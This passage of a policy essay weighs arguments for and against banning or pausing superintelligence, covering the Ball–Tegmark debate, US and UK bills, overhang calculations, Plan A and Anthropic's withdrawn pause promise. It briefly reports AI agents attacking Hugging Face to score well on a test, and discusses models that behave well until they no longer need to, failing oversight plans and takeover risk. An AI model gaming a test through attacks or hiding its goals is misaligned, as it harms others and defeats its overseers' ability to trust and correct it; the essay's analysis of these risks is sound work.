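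Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, which he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The real number was about 10,000 worldwide and very few in the United States, where an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug because the company hadn't shown that it was safe. The true story helps Tegmark more than his version does, since it shows a licensing system working. But it also helps Ball, because Congress responded to the scandal in 1962 by requiring proof that new medicines were effective as well as safe, although effectiveness had not been the problem with thalidomide.

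Ball expects the same thing to happen with AI. A regulator for such a general technology would need either a very broad remit or a very narrow one, and he doubts that democratic politics would keep it narrow. People whose jobs or profits were at risk would press it to block useful models. He also pointed out that aviation regulators check specific claims about an aircraft's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash. He doesn't know what the equivalent would be for a general AI system. Rules also preserve the assumptions of the people who wrote them. The FDA's large trials, for example, measure average results, so they are poorly suited to the personalised treatments that he thinks many cancers need.

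Both men made concessions. Ball agreed that lawsuits can't deal with a disaster whose costs exceed everything the company responsible owns, and that such risks are a classic case for rules made in advance. He thought general safety standards for AI would take a decade or more to develop. When Tegmark asked whether superintelligence might arrive before then, he answered, "Maybe. Yes." He also said he wouldn't support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but that the results of those votes wouldn't worry him.

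Tegmark agreed that learning from accidents is the right approach for most technologies, including most AI tools. He also accepted that a board with a vague remit might block a good model for displacing jobs. He said he would be very happy to start with a single light requirement, that companies make a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

Ball and Tegmark did not differ much over a test for takeover alone, but they disagreed widely about how likely a takeover is. Ball put the chance that AI systems seize control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent without something like an FDA for AI.

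Neither number is strong evidence. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball later wrote that he had made his up on the spot because he considers the whole concept unserious. Tegmark cited a paper he had written with students on one popular plan for control, in which weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. He said the plan failed 92 per cent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That result covers only one plan, and others might do better.

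The gap between Ball's and Tegmark's estimates of doom still explains most of their disagreement about tyranny. Suppose, for simplicity, that a lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction and that a ban would remove all the danger from AI. On Ball's figure, the ban does more harm than good if it carries more than a one in 10,000 chance of tyranny, which any powerful world authority surely would. On Tegmark's figure, the ban is worth having unless it is nearly certain to lead to tyranny. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, who signed the Statement, can't get his own estimate of doom below 1 per cent. An estimate of 1 per cent would justify a ban with a one in 200 chance of tyranny, but not one with a one in 50 chance.

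Ball said his worst scenario was "basically tyranny". He described a state in which a few people control some tool of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and most people have very little say over their lives. He called this outcome very likely and said licensing would make it substantially more likely. If it is very likely even without licensing, only the added risk counts against licensing, and Ball didn't estimate it.

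### Whether licensing is the same demand

Tegmark's licensing law answers part of the argument from tyranny, mainly because it demands something different from the Statement. A national regulator needs no power over other countries, and it can license several competing companies, so the law doesn't require a monopoly. The law also removes the veto that the Statement gives the public, because experts decide by weighing benefits against harms.

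The timing also differs, because the Statement forbids development, while most of what Tegmark described was approval before release. A drug company can make and test a new compound before anyone approves it for sale, but a superintelligence that was beyond control might do damage while still in the laboratory. The comparison with reactors avoids this problem, since a reactor's builder needs permission to begin. In September 2026 the Institute asked for licences both before development and before release.

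If nobody can show that a superintelligence would stay under control, a licensing law that requires such a demonstration would block superintelligence as completely as a ban, without having to define it. The law would also apply to any powerful model that experts thought might be harmful, including many that the Statement would not prohibit. Although its tone is gentler, it would therefore cover more than the ban, and Ball fears broad reach more than anything else about regulation. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution* thinks the reliance on the FDA comparison supports Ball's view that the petition would be hard to turn into policy. In his closing speech, Ball correctly remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself.

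### Leaving the field to China

The other argument about enforcement, that a pause would benefit China, is older than the Statement. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the Institute's six-month pause for this reason in April 2023. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, gave the same reason for doubting that his country could pause on its own. Two months later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, signed the introduction to an AI action plan entitled *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

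Some critics argue that a ban restrains only those who obey it. Advanced AI brings economic and military power, so a rival that cheats or never signs would overtake the countries that comply, and somebody would still build superintelligence.

How good this argument is depends on who stops and on whether anyone can control the result:

| Who stops | If its makers can control superintelligence | If nobody can |
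|---|---|---|
| Both the US and China | Both give up the benefits | Both avoid the disaster |
| Only the US | China gains the advantage | The disaster still happens, perhaps later |
| Neither | Whoever is first gains the advantage | The disaster happens |

A ban by the United States alone would at best buy some time and at worst give China the advantage. The argument is therefore strong against a permanent ban in one country, and the host of *The Cognitive Revolution* admits that such a ban would carry competitive risks that its supporters can't easily dismiss. The argument is much weaker against a ban that both countries keep, which is what the Institute wants, because critics must also argue that China would refuse or cheat.

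Tegmark doesn't think enforcing a ban would be worse than the danger. He told Ball that people confuse two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military dominance, and win by building tools they can control. The other is a race to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called "a suicide race". He argued that the Chinese Communist Party values control too much to let a Chinese company build something that might overthrow it.

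Tegmark's evidence was a story from Elon Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence, not the Communist Party, would end up running China. According to Tegmark, the officials looked unhappy, and China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The story is second-hand, and the dates don't fit well. Beijing had published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, before Musk's visit at the end of May, and they dealt largely with what chatbots may tell people.

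Slightly better evidence is that the head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, signed the Statement. Xi Jinping also told a conference in Shanghai that AI would "always remain under human control", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained about "fearmongering" in response to an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All of this is consistent with China wanting superintelligence very much if its leaders came to believe they could control it.

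Trump also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, it could pause for a while and still be ahead, although a ban with no end date would eventually erase any lead. Ball is less worried about China than the officials he used to work with are. He told Shapira that China becoming the dominant technological power would be bad, but not the worst possible outcome.

The fears about tyranny and China can't both come true under the same ban, since the first requires enforcement that works everywhere and the second requires enforcement that fails. Critics can still argue that any ban would either lead to tyranny if it were strong or reward cheats if it were weak. An agreement among the few countries able to build superintelligence, with each checking the others, would avoid this dilemma. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favour a deal of this kind, modelled on nuclear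 arms control. Trump told the UN that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, but that objection applies less clearly to a deal between two governments, which Senator Bernie Sanders urged him to seek when Xi visited Washington the same week.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Legislators in two countries have turned the demand into bills. Perrigo reported on both bills for TIME in early September (*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar published their bill on 23 September.

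Sanders and Casar's ban would be permanent, unlike the Institute's. Their proposal would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Their summary proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for offenders, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would monitor leading systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

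The bill's ban is permanent and needs no approved project to build superintelligence, so it avoids the part of the tyranny argument that Ball has pressed hardest. It also does not create a world authority. But it would give a great deal of power to a cabinet department whose secretary answers to the president, so Sanders and Casar would be giving that power to Trump and then to whoever succeeds him.

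The bill is more vulnerable to the argument about China. It would make international agreements and export controls a goal of American policy, but its ban and domestic pause would not depend on other countries agreeing. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause on those grounds. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who has called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, and that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Even if the next Congress supported the bill, it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

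On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Britain to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, which adds that bills of this type rarely become law. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also create "monitoring and control powers". More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Earlier in the year, in a House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief,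 it had promised to legislate carefully and keep the country "globally competitive".

The US government had begun restricting AI models without a ban. Fortune reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting leading systems and releasing them selectively, "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. This gives Ball some support, because it shows how officials may use such power. It also weakens his case against a law, since officials already have this power and a good statute could limit it by defining when they may use it and letting courts review their actions.

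Heads of state chose something much milder. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious accidents. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 by the next day. The leaders also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call governments together when AI systems passed certain levels of ability. Those powers would fall far short of the power to shut down a data centre. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the call did little to reassure anyone who fears that one of them would go on alone.

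The Institute welcomed the call but asked for more. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called the proposed institution and the companies' offer to admit inspectors "excellent first steps". He warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in return. He also wanted governments to prepare for a deal that included both China and the United States.

The market bans that Aguirre had demanded four days earlier need neither a world authority nor any other country's consent. They would pressure a company that depends on foreign customers but wouldn't stop a government from building superintelligence for its own armed forces.

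By November a smaller group had agreed to something more detailed, though not a ban. France and five other countries signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists three areas of consensus, which are predictable regulation, quick progress on transparency and risk management, and rigorous evaluation. The signatories promised to develop common methods for testing leading models, including for loss of control, and to publish results that weren't sensitive. A year earlier, Ball had told Tegmark that he would have been open to a similar statement asking companies for guarantees about the evaluation of their models.

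## The objection that a pause or ban would make AI less safe

The governments and companies behind the Paris call expect more powerful models to keep coming and want good tests for them. Some critics of the Institute think that continuing to build and test these models is also the safest course. They accept that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but believe that stopping would make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, the premise that only a prohibition would be enough is false, because weaker measures would leave people safer.

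### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose (2023), then a researcher at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, gave the first full version of this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, six months after the pause letter. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AIs suddenly become much more capable and people have no time to correct mistakes. She expects progress to be gradual without a pause, because each increase in computation improves a model by less than the last. Each new system would be only a little stronger than the one before, and people could use models they had already tested to help align it.

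She thinks a pause would undermine this, because safety researchers would have only old models to study and careless developers would carry on after careful ones had stopped. Chips would also keep improving, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. She assumes that in practice a pause would bind only some Western countries and wouldn't restrict chip research. She also opposes a worldwide pause, because she thinks the power to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

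No government has imposed a pause, so nobody has tested her predictions directly. But later events cast doubt on her confidence that developers would correct mistakes as they went. In 2023 she found it difficult to imagine a model much better aligned than GPT-4. In the summer of 2026, far stronger OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test. The incident also partly supports her argument, because researchers with only GPT-4 to study would probably never have seen a model do this.

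### Whether safety research needs new models

Belrose thinks safety research works like other engineering, in which people watch a system fail, correct it and watch again. She writes that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory and ran toy experiments, and she thinks much of that work misled people about how AI would turn out. She expects a pause to bring another such "winter" for safety research.

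If a pause began now, though, researchers could still spend years studying existing models, including the most capable ones, and would not be back where they were in 2019. The Superintelligence Statement would restrict them even less, because it allows new models that fall short of superintelligence.

What they learned might not hold for stronger systems, because an AI with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer needed to. Daniel Kokotajlo stresses this danger in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Belrose thinks training prevents it. Gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a model's numbers to improve its results, acts on everything inside the model. She argues that it would remove a secret plan to kill people, because the plan wouldn't help the model earn approval. One of her readers replied that nobody could yet tell whether a model had learned to behave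 well everywhere or only in settings like its training. If that is still true, newer models won't by themselves provide the feedback she wants.

Kokotajlo agrees with Belrose that researchers need better models than they have. He doubts that people could solve alignment in ten years without AI, and hopes that systems as good as human researchers will help. But he disagrees with her about how fast anyone can safely build such systems.

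### Who would stop and who would carry on

Belrose predicts that if only some countries paused, their least cautious researchers would work remotely for laboratories elsewhere, other governments would try to attract the industry, and illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad. As rivals caught up, politicians would face pressure to end the pause all at once, which she considers the most dangerous way to end it.

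The leading companies' advantage is small enough to make this plausible. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. If Z.ai kept up its pace, a six-month pause in the United States would erase nearly all of that lead. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies would slow down too, because they make much of their progress by following American ones. But that reason would no longer apply once they caught up.

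*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records an online conversation that left its writer, an advocate of a pause, more wary of one. The other speaker, antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs, argues that few people outside the leading companies look for better training methods because the market expects the leaders to find them first. If the leaders had to stop, that research would become worthwhile for others, and much of it could run on chips that nobody tracks. Antra expects limits on training to last three or four years at most before somebody breaks them. The disagreement is partly about values, since antra sees some good in futures where humans have lost power, as long as life and a variety of conscious minds survive, and so has less reason than the Institute to fear a loss of control.

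This line of argument assumes that the developers who stop are the careful ones. A pause would bind Anthropic, which says it wants the world to have the option of one (*Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026), but it would also bind OpenAI, whose test led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### How far AI would jump

The usual name for the jump at the end of a pause is an overhang. If a pause stops companies from training larger models but doesn't stop chips from improving, then on the day it ends the same money buys a much larger model. When chips double in performance per dollar every *d* years, a pause of *T* years leaves a jump of

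2^(*T*/*d*).

If *d* is two years, a six-month pause would lead to a 1.2-fold jump and a five-year pause to a 5.7-fold jump. Belrose used the doubling time from 2006 to 2021, 2.5 years, which gives a 16-fold jump after a decade. Chips have since improved faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 1.7 years, which would make the jump after five years about 7.5-fold.

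These numbers are smaller than they look. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, mostly because companies use more chips and train for longer. A jump of 5.7 times therefore equals only about 13 months of normal growth, or 15 months if normal growth is fourfold. The jump after the six-month pause that the Institute asked for in 2023 would have equaled less than six weeks of normal growth.

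Methods also improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that other estimates are close. Together, better methods and more computation normally amount to about 15-fold growth a year. The table shows how much would accumulate during a five-year pause if various kinds of progress continued at their usual rates. The last row is for the case where companies also kept buying chips, whose combined computing power grows 2.5 times a year.

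| What keeps growing during the pause | Jump after five years | Share of the pause that the jump cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 5.7 times | 13 per cent |
| Chip performance per dollar, and methods | about 1,400 times | 53 per cent |
| Total computing power of chips sold, and methods | about 24,000 times | 74 per cent |

The shares are the same for a pause of any length, because all these quantities grow exponentially. Even in the last row, a five-year pause delays AI by more than a year. Belrose objects that the other three and a half years or so of progress would arrive almost at once.

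The rate for methods is the most uncertain number in the table. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says it could be tenfold a year or more, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. At tenfold a year, the jump in the second row would cancel 68 per cent of the pause.

The calculation also leaves out factors that would make the jump smaller or slower. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies that had not built any during the pause couldn't use the cheaper chips straight away. By Belrose's own account of diminishing returns, a model with 5.7 times the computation would be better, but by much less than 5.7 times. Methods would probably also improve more slowly during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes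 most of the past gain to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the scale of training, and a pause would forbid large training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) likewise treats spending on computation as the source of better methods, so cutting that spending would slow their improvement.

The calculation also leaves out two things that make the jump more dangerous. Cheaper chips strengthen even existing models, because a model can try more ideas and check more of its own work for the same money. And AI systems, rather than people, might do the research after the pause. Extra chips would then speed up the research itself, and normal growth would no longer predict the pace of progress.

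There are few historical examples of an overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (Heninger, 2023) reviews several hundred graphs of technical progress, looking for a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid recovery. The closest example it found was the land speed record, which rose little between 1939 and 1963, then climbed rapidly for two years after drivers gained access to jet engines, a wartime invention for aircraft. Heninger suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely, that money and talent leave a banned field, and that suppliers improve their products more slowly after losing a major customer. The point about suppliers fits AI chips well, but the point about governments supports Bostrom's fear that a ban would become permanent.

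Heninger later added that US naval tonnage between the world wars seems to show an overhang, and perhaps Italy's does too, but no other great power's does. This exception deserves some weight because treaties limited warship construction in those years, and the Institute hopes for a treaty on AI.

### If the ban collapses

Belrose was criticising a timed pause. The Institute's prohibition is meant to end only after scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, so a sudden jump at that point would matter much less. Governments could also raise the limits in stages, though Belrose doubts that they would manage this because she expects the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture war. Requiring scientific agreement gives no protection if the ban collapses because a country withdraws or cheats, and the jump would be larger the longer the ban had lasted.

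A ban could also cover chips, but Belrose thinks this would be much harder politically because people use the same chips for games and science. Aguirre's cap avoids part of the problem because he sets it in operations, not dollars. A better chip therefore doesn't make a larger model legal, though it does make it cheaper to train one illegally.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a middle course between racing and stopping. Its *AI 2040* is a recommendation, whereas its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. In Plan A of *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

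Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the old ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides' auditors could inspect. The group expects to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a runaway. Both countries would raise the permitted level of AI together, then halt in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They would keep those systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment.

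Alexander also gives two reasons why the plan keeps moving. Arms agreements tend not to last, like the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026. Better chips and methods would also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university's computers, which no inspector could monitor.

Plan A deals with two of Belrose's worries, since researchers get better models to study and the main rivals slow down together. But it makes the overhang worse, because the countries keep building chips. Kokotajlo admits that if the deal broke down, they could race with ten or even a hundred times more computation than before. Under the plan, total computation grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes a runaway about five times faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*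 (2026) uses these figures to calculate that a runaway that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

To deter cheating, the plan would let each side destroy the other's chips. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other government kept authorising them. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres, because it could expect to lose its own in return. Nuclear deterrence relies on this fear of retaliation to prevent strikes, but here the fear would protect a country that cheated.

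Forethought would rather ban new data centres and chip factories and let methods improve slowly, because governments could allow more chips later much more easily than they could destroy existing ones. This plan also has a weakness, because better methods, unlike factories, can leak to secret projects.

How much an overhang matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Forethought says that if a runaway was coming anyway and was 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up would make little difference. If the risk was 10 per cent and AI would otherwise have advanced gradually, the plan could create a new danger. This explains much of the disagreement between Belrose and Kokotajlo. She expects gradual progress, which a pause could ruin, whereas he thinks a runaway is likely within a few years if nobody intervenes.

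Some people who share Kokotajlo's fears would prefer to shut down AI development entirely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the plan's creators consider a shutdown too unstable and too hard to agree on, although one of them said in an online discussion that it "might even be better". Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people who work on alignment with AI systems to settle on wrong answers, but he sees some hope in Plan A because the attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to stop. The plan's creators put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does.

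The plan may already be too slow, because it has a new American president make the deal in 2029, and in November 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that it expected the runaway in 2027. By then the project had also turned to measures that one country could take alone. The first option in its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is a compulsory temporary pause on improving the leading models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

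### Wenger's change of mind

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, turned down earlier appeals for a pause but signed the Superintelligence Statement in 2026. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on his blog Continuations, explains that he had hoped the leading companies would make more progress on alignment and that society would use the time to prepare. In the month before he signed, he concluded that AI's abilities had advanced far beyond both. He helps fund several unusual lines of safety research, including work that brings alignment into the earliest stage of training, and he wants to give them time before recursive self-improvement takes off. Belrose expects a pause to hold back safety research, but Wenger thinks that without one the research will finish too late to be useful.

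Later the same week, in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, he proposed that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Satellites can spot such sites by their heat and power use, and inspectors could count chips and visit at short notice, much as they do with nuclear material. He thinks the companies would benefit too, because their customers will need years to make full use of present models, and no company can slow down alone without falling behind. His limit would slow the build-up of chips that makes Plan A's overhang so large, though each gigawatt would still support more computation every year as chips improved.

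## Safety researchers who prefer to work with the companies

Wenger signed the Superintelligence Statement because he no longer expected the companies to make AI safe in time. Many safety researchers share his doubt but think they can do more good by working in or with the companies than by demanding a prohibition. If the right employees can persuade the leading developers to test carefully, share what they learn and slow down when it matters, weaker measures might be enough, and a public campaign against those developers could lose more influence than it gains.

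### Tegmark's two camps

Within days of the Statement's launch in October 2025, Tegmark published a post that sorted people in AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members usually argue that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B opposes racing at all, because it expects the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or deadly. Tegmark added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary promises by the companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

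In his experience most people, including senior decision-makers, had never heard of this split and thought people were simply for or against AI. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about extinction had hidden the split, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it alongside people who wanted to stop them. The Superintelligence Statement exposed it, since none of the American chief executives Tegmark asked would sign.

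Some readers didn't recognise themselves in either camp. One was annoyed that Tegmark seemed not to understand the view that people should try hard for worldwide coordination, prepare safety measures in case it fails, and not expect a fairly responsible developer to stop alone. Someone with this view could still sign the Statement, which asks for a prohibition on everyone and doesn't ask any company to stop first. The OpenAI employee who found the Statement too vague to sign has said that AI needs thoughtful regulation, so they don't fit Camp A well either.

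Others feared that the post, whose title asked readers which side they were on, would turn a disagreement into a fight between factions. One critic of the title pointed to climate change in the United States, where more people came to doubt human-caused warming even as the evidence for it grew, because the question had become one of political identity. The critic thought that people who urge caution about AI have good arguments but are few, so they should want a discussion rather than a fight. Another participant doubted the comparison, since most countries never split over climate in this way and polarisation hadn't much changed what governments did about it. A third thought the fight already existed. In this person's view, building something that may kill everyone isn't an opinion about AI safety, and calling it one only makes it look respectable.

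*Which side* was at least a poor question to ask the employees Tegmark most wanted to reach, who agreed with the Statement but feared for their careers. Asking them to join a camp opposed to their colleagues makes it harder for them to agree with him.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a response from someone who expects alignment to be very hard, sorts plans instead of people. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build superintelligence later, under better conditions. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race continues. One person can support both. The writer believes that far more money goes to Plan 2. If so, even someone who thinks Plan 2 is more likely to work might conclude that an extra researcher would achieve more on Plan 1, because so few people have tried the obvious ways to pursue it.

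The writer also suspects that some people at the companies want status and have convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. Sincere researchers work beside them, pick up their reluctance to support Plan 1, and would probably move closer to these colleagues if forced to choose sides.

In the discussion underneath, one participant who campaigns for a halt listed ten such biases, including wealth, the wish to feel important and a dislike of doing nothing. But this participant had also met researchers who understood the whole argument that alignment is hard and sincerely didn't accept it. Some thought a runaway was unlikely. Others thought people could keep AI at a level where it still accepts correction. Some expected that no government would agree to a serious halt until it had seen something frightening, so they wanted to build it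 first, show it to world leaders and then use their lead to work on safety. Another participant objected that the two plans do compete, because a person who expects to align AI has a reason to go faster.

That last objection is sound for work inside a company, because a researcher who makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the sales pay for the next model. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* still describes what people believe better than Tegmark does.

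### The case for going inside

The case for working with the companies took shape in 2023. That October Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, published *We're Not Ready*. He wrote that he would have the whole world pause if he could, but he was unsure whether a pause that bound only some developers would help. He preferred what companies call scaling policies, in which a company names in advance the dangerous abilities it will test for and the protections each would require, and promises to stop if it can't provide them.

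Karnofsky thought such policies could win over people who would never support an immediate pause. Someone who expects dangerous AI to be decades away can still agree that a model able to help make a bioweapon should be well protected against theft. If several companies adopted such rules, governments could later make them compulsory. He recognised the risk that people would mistake voluntary promises for regulation. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and he has since joined the company.

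Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how AI might go catastrophically wrong. He left for Anthropic in late 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that a leading developer can do useful things that outsiders can't do, or can't do as well. It can study alarming behaviour in the newest models and publish the results. It can show that a safety practice is practical. When it warns a government, officials can't easily dismiss it as ignorant or hostile to technology. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its part in speeding up the AI race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

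He also disagrees that everyone worried about AI should work to restrain it from outside the companies. He argues that restraint provides time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe, and that a company also promotes restraint when it publishes credible evidence of danger and supports good regulation.

Carlsmith puts the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's whole future at 10 per cent or more, and says Anthropic itself might be the cause. He thinks no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plans he knows of are to "get lucky" or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem very quickly. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk at present, so the only good reason to try is that someone else will otherwise. He would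 like a worldwide agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

That is close to the Institute's own demand, so Carlsmith disagrees with the Institute almost entirely about strategy. One reader said his post fully justified not working at Anthropic but reached the opposite conclusion, and wished he would lobby for a treaty instead. Another thought he had simply weighed the same considerations differently.

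Carlsmith considers whether a careful company should stop first, in the hope that others will follow. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Some decision theorists argue that you should stop if the other player reasons just as you do, since you will both make the same choice. Carlsmith thinks this argument fails here because some competitors have said, in effect, that they will continue regardless. Their choices don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't expect them to follow if it stops.

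He may be right about those competitors, but they could all make the same argument. Five companies could each carry on because they believe the other four are less careful, though at most one of them would be right.

His picture of the industry without Anthropic also depends on how much the company hastens superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a report by METR, a group that tests AI systems, as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI to build AI has nearly doubled the speed of development. As an illustration, if superintelligence were four years off with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk on arrival would be 13.1 per cent. If one company doubled the pace of the whole field, superintelligence would arrive after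 two years, at a risk of 16.2 per cent. The company would have to lower the risk by about three percentage points in other ways to offset the increase.

This is probably too harsh on Anthropic. A speed-up inside one company doesn't double the pace everywhere, and rivals were working on the same methods. AI might also speed up safety research, as the companies hope. But Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much good or harm Anthropic does, and says he is less sure than he would like to be that the good outweighs the harm.

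He is wary of any argument for inside influence that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling cost to its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident it would.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. It included a promise that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, later summarised as one to stop building if the models' abilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026.

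Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not make anyone safer, because if careful developers halted, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that with AI advancing so fast, it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to be more open about risks and to do safety work at least as good as its competitors'. It would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

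The commenter who told Tegmark that a fairly responsible developer shouldn't stop alone reasoned the same way. People who hold that view can't consistently call the change a betrayal, and some of them may think the original promise was a mistake. The change does much more damage to Karnofsky's 2023 plan, because he hoped that companies' promises would become a model for law. The promise to stop disappeared before any government had made it compulsory, and it disappeared because of competition, which it was supposed to withstand. Carlsmith had written a few months earlier that revisions to such policies show how little one can rely on them as the stakes rise.

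Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the policy never deserved much trust, because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary failures and misuse. She accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

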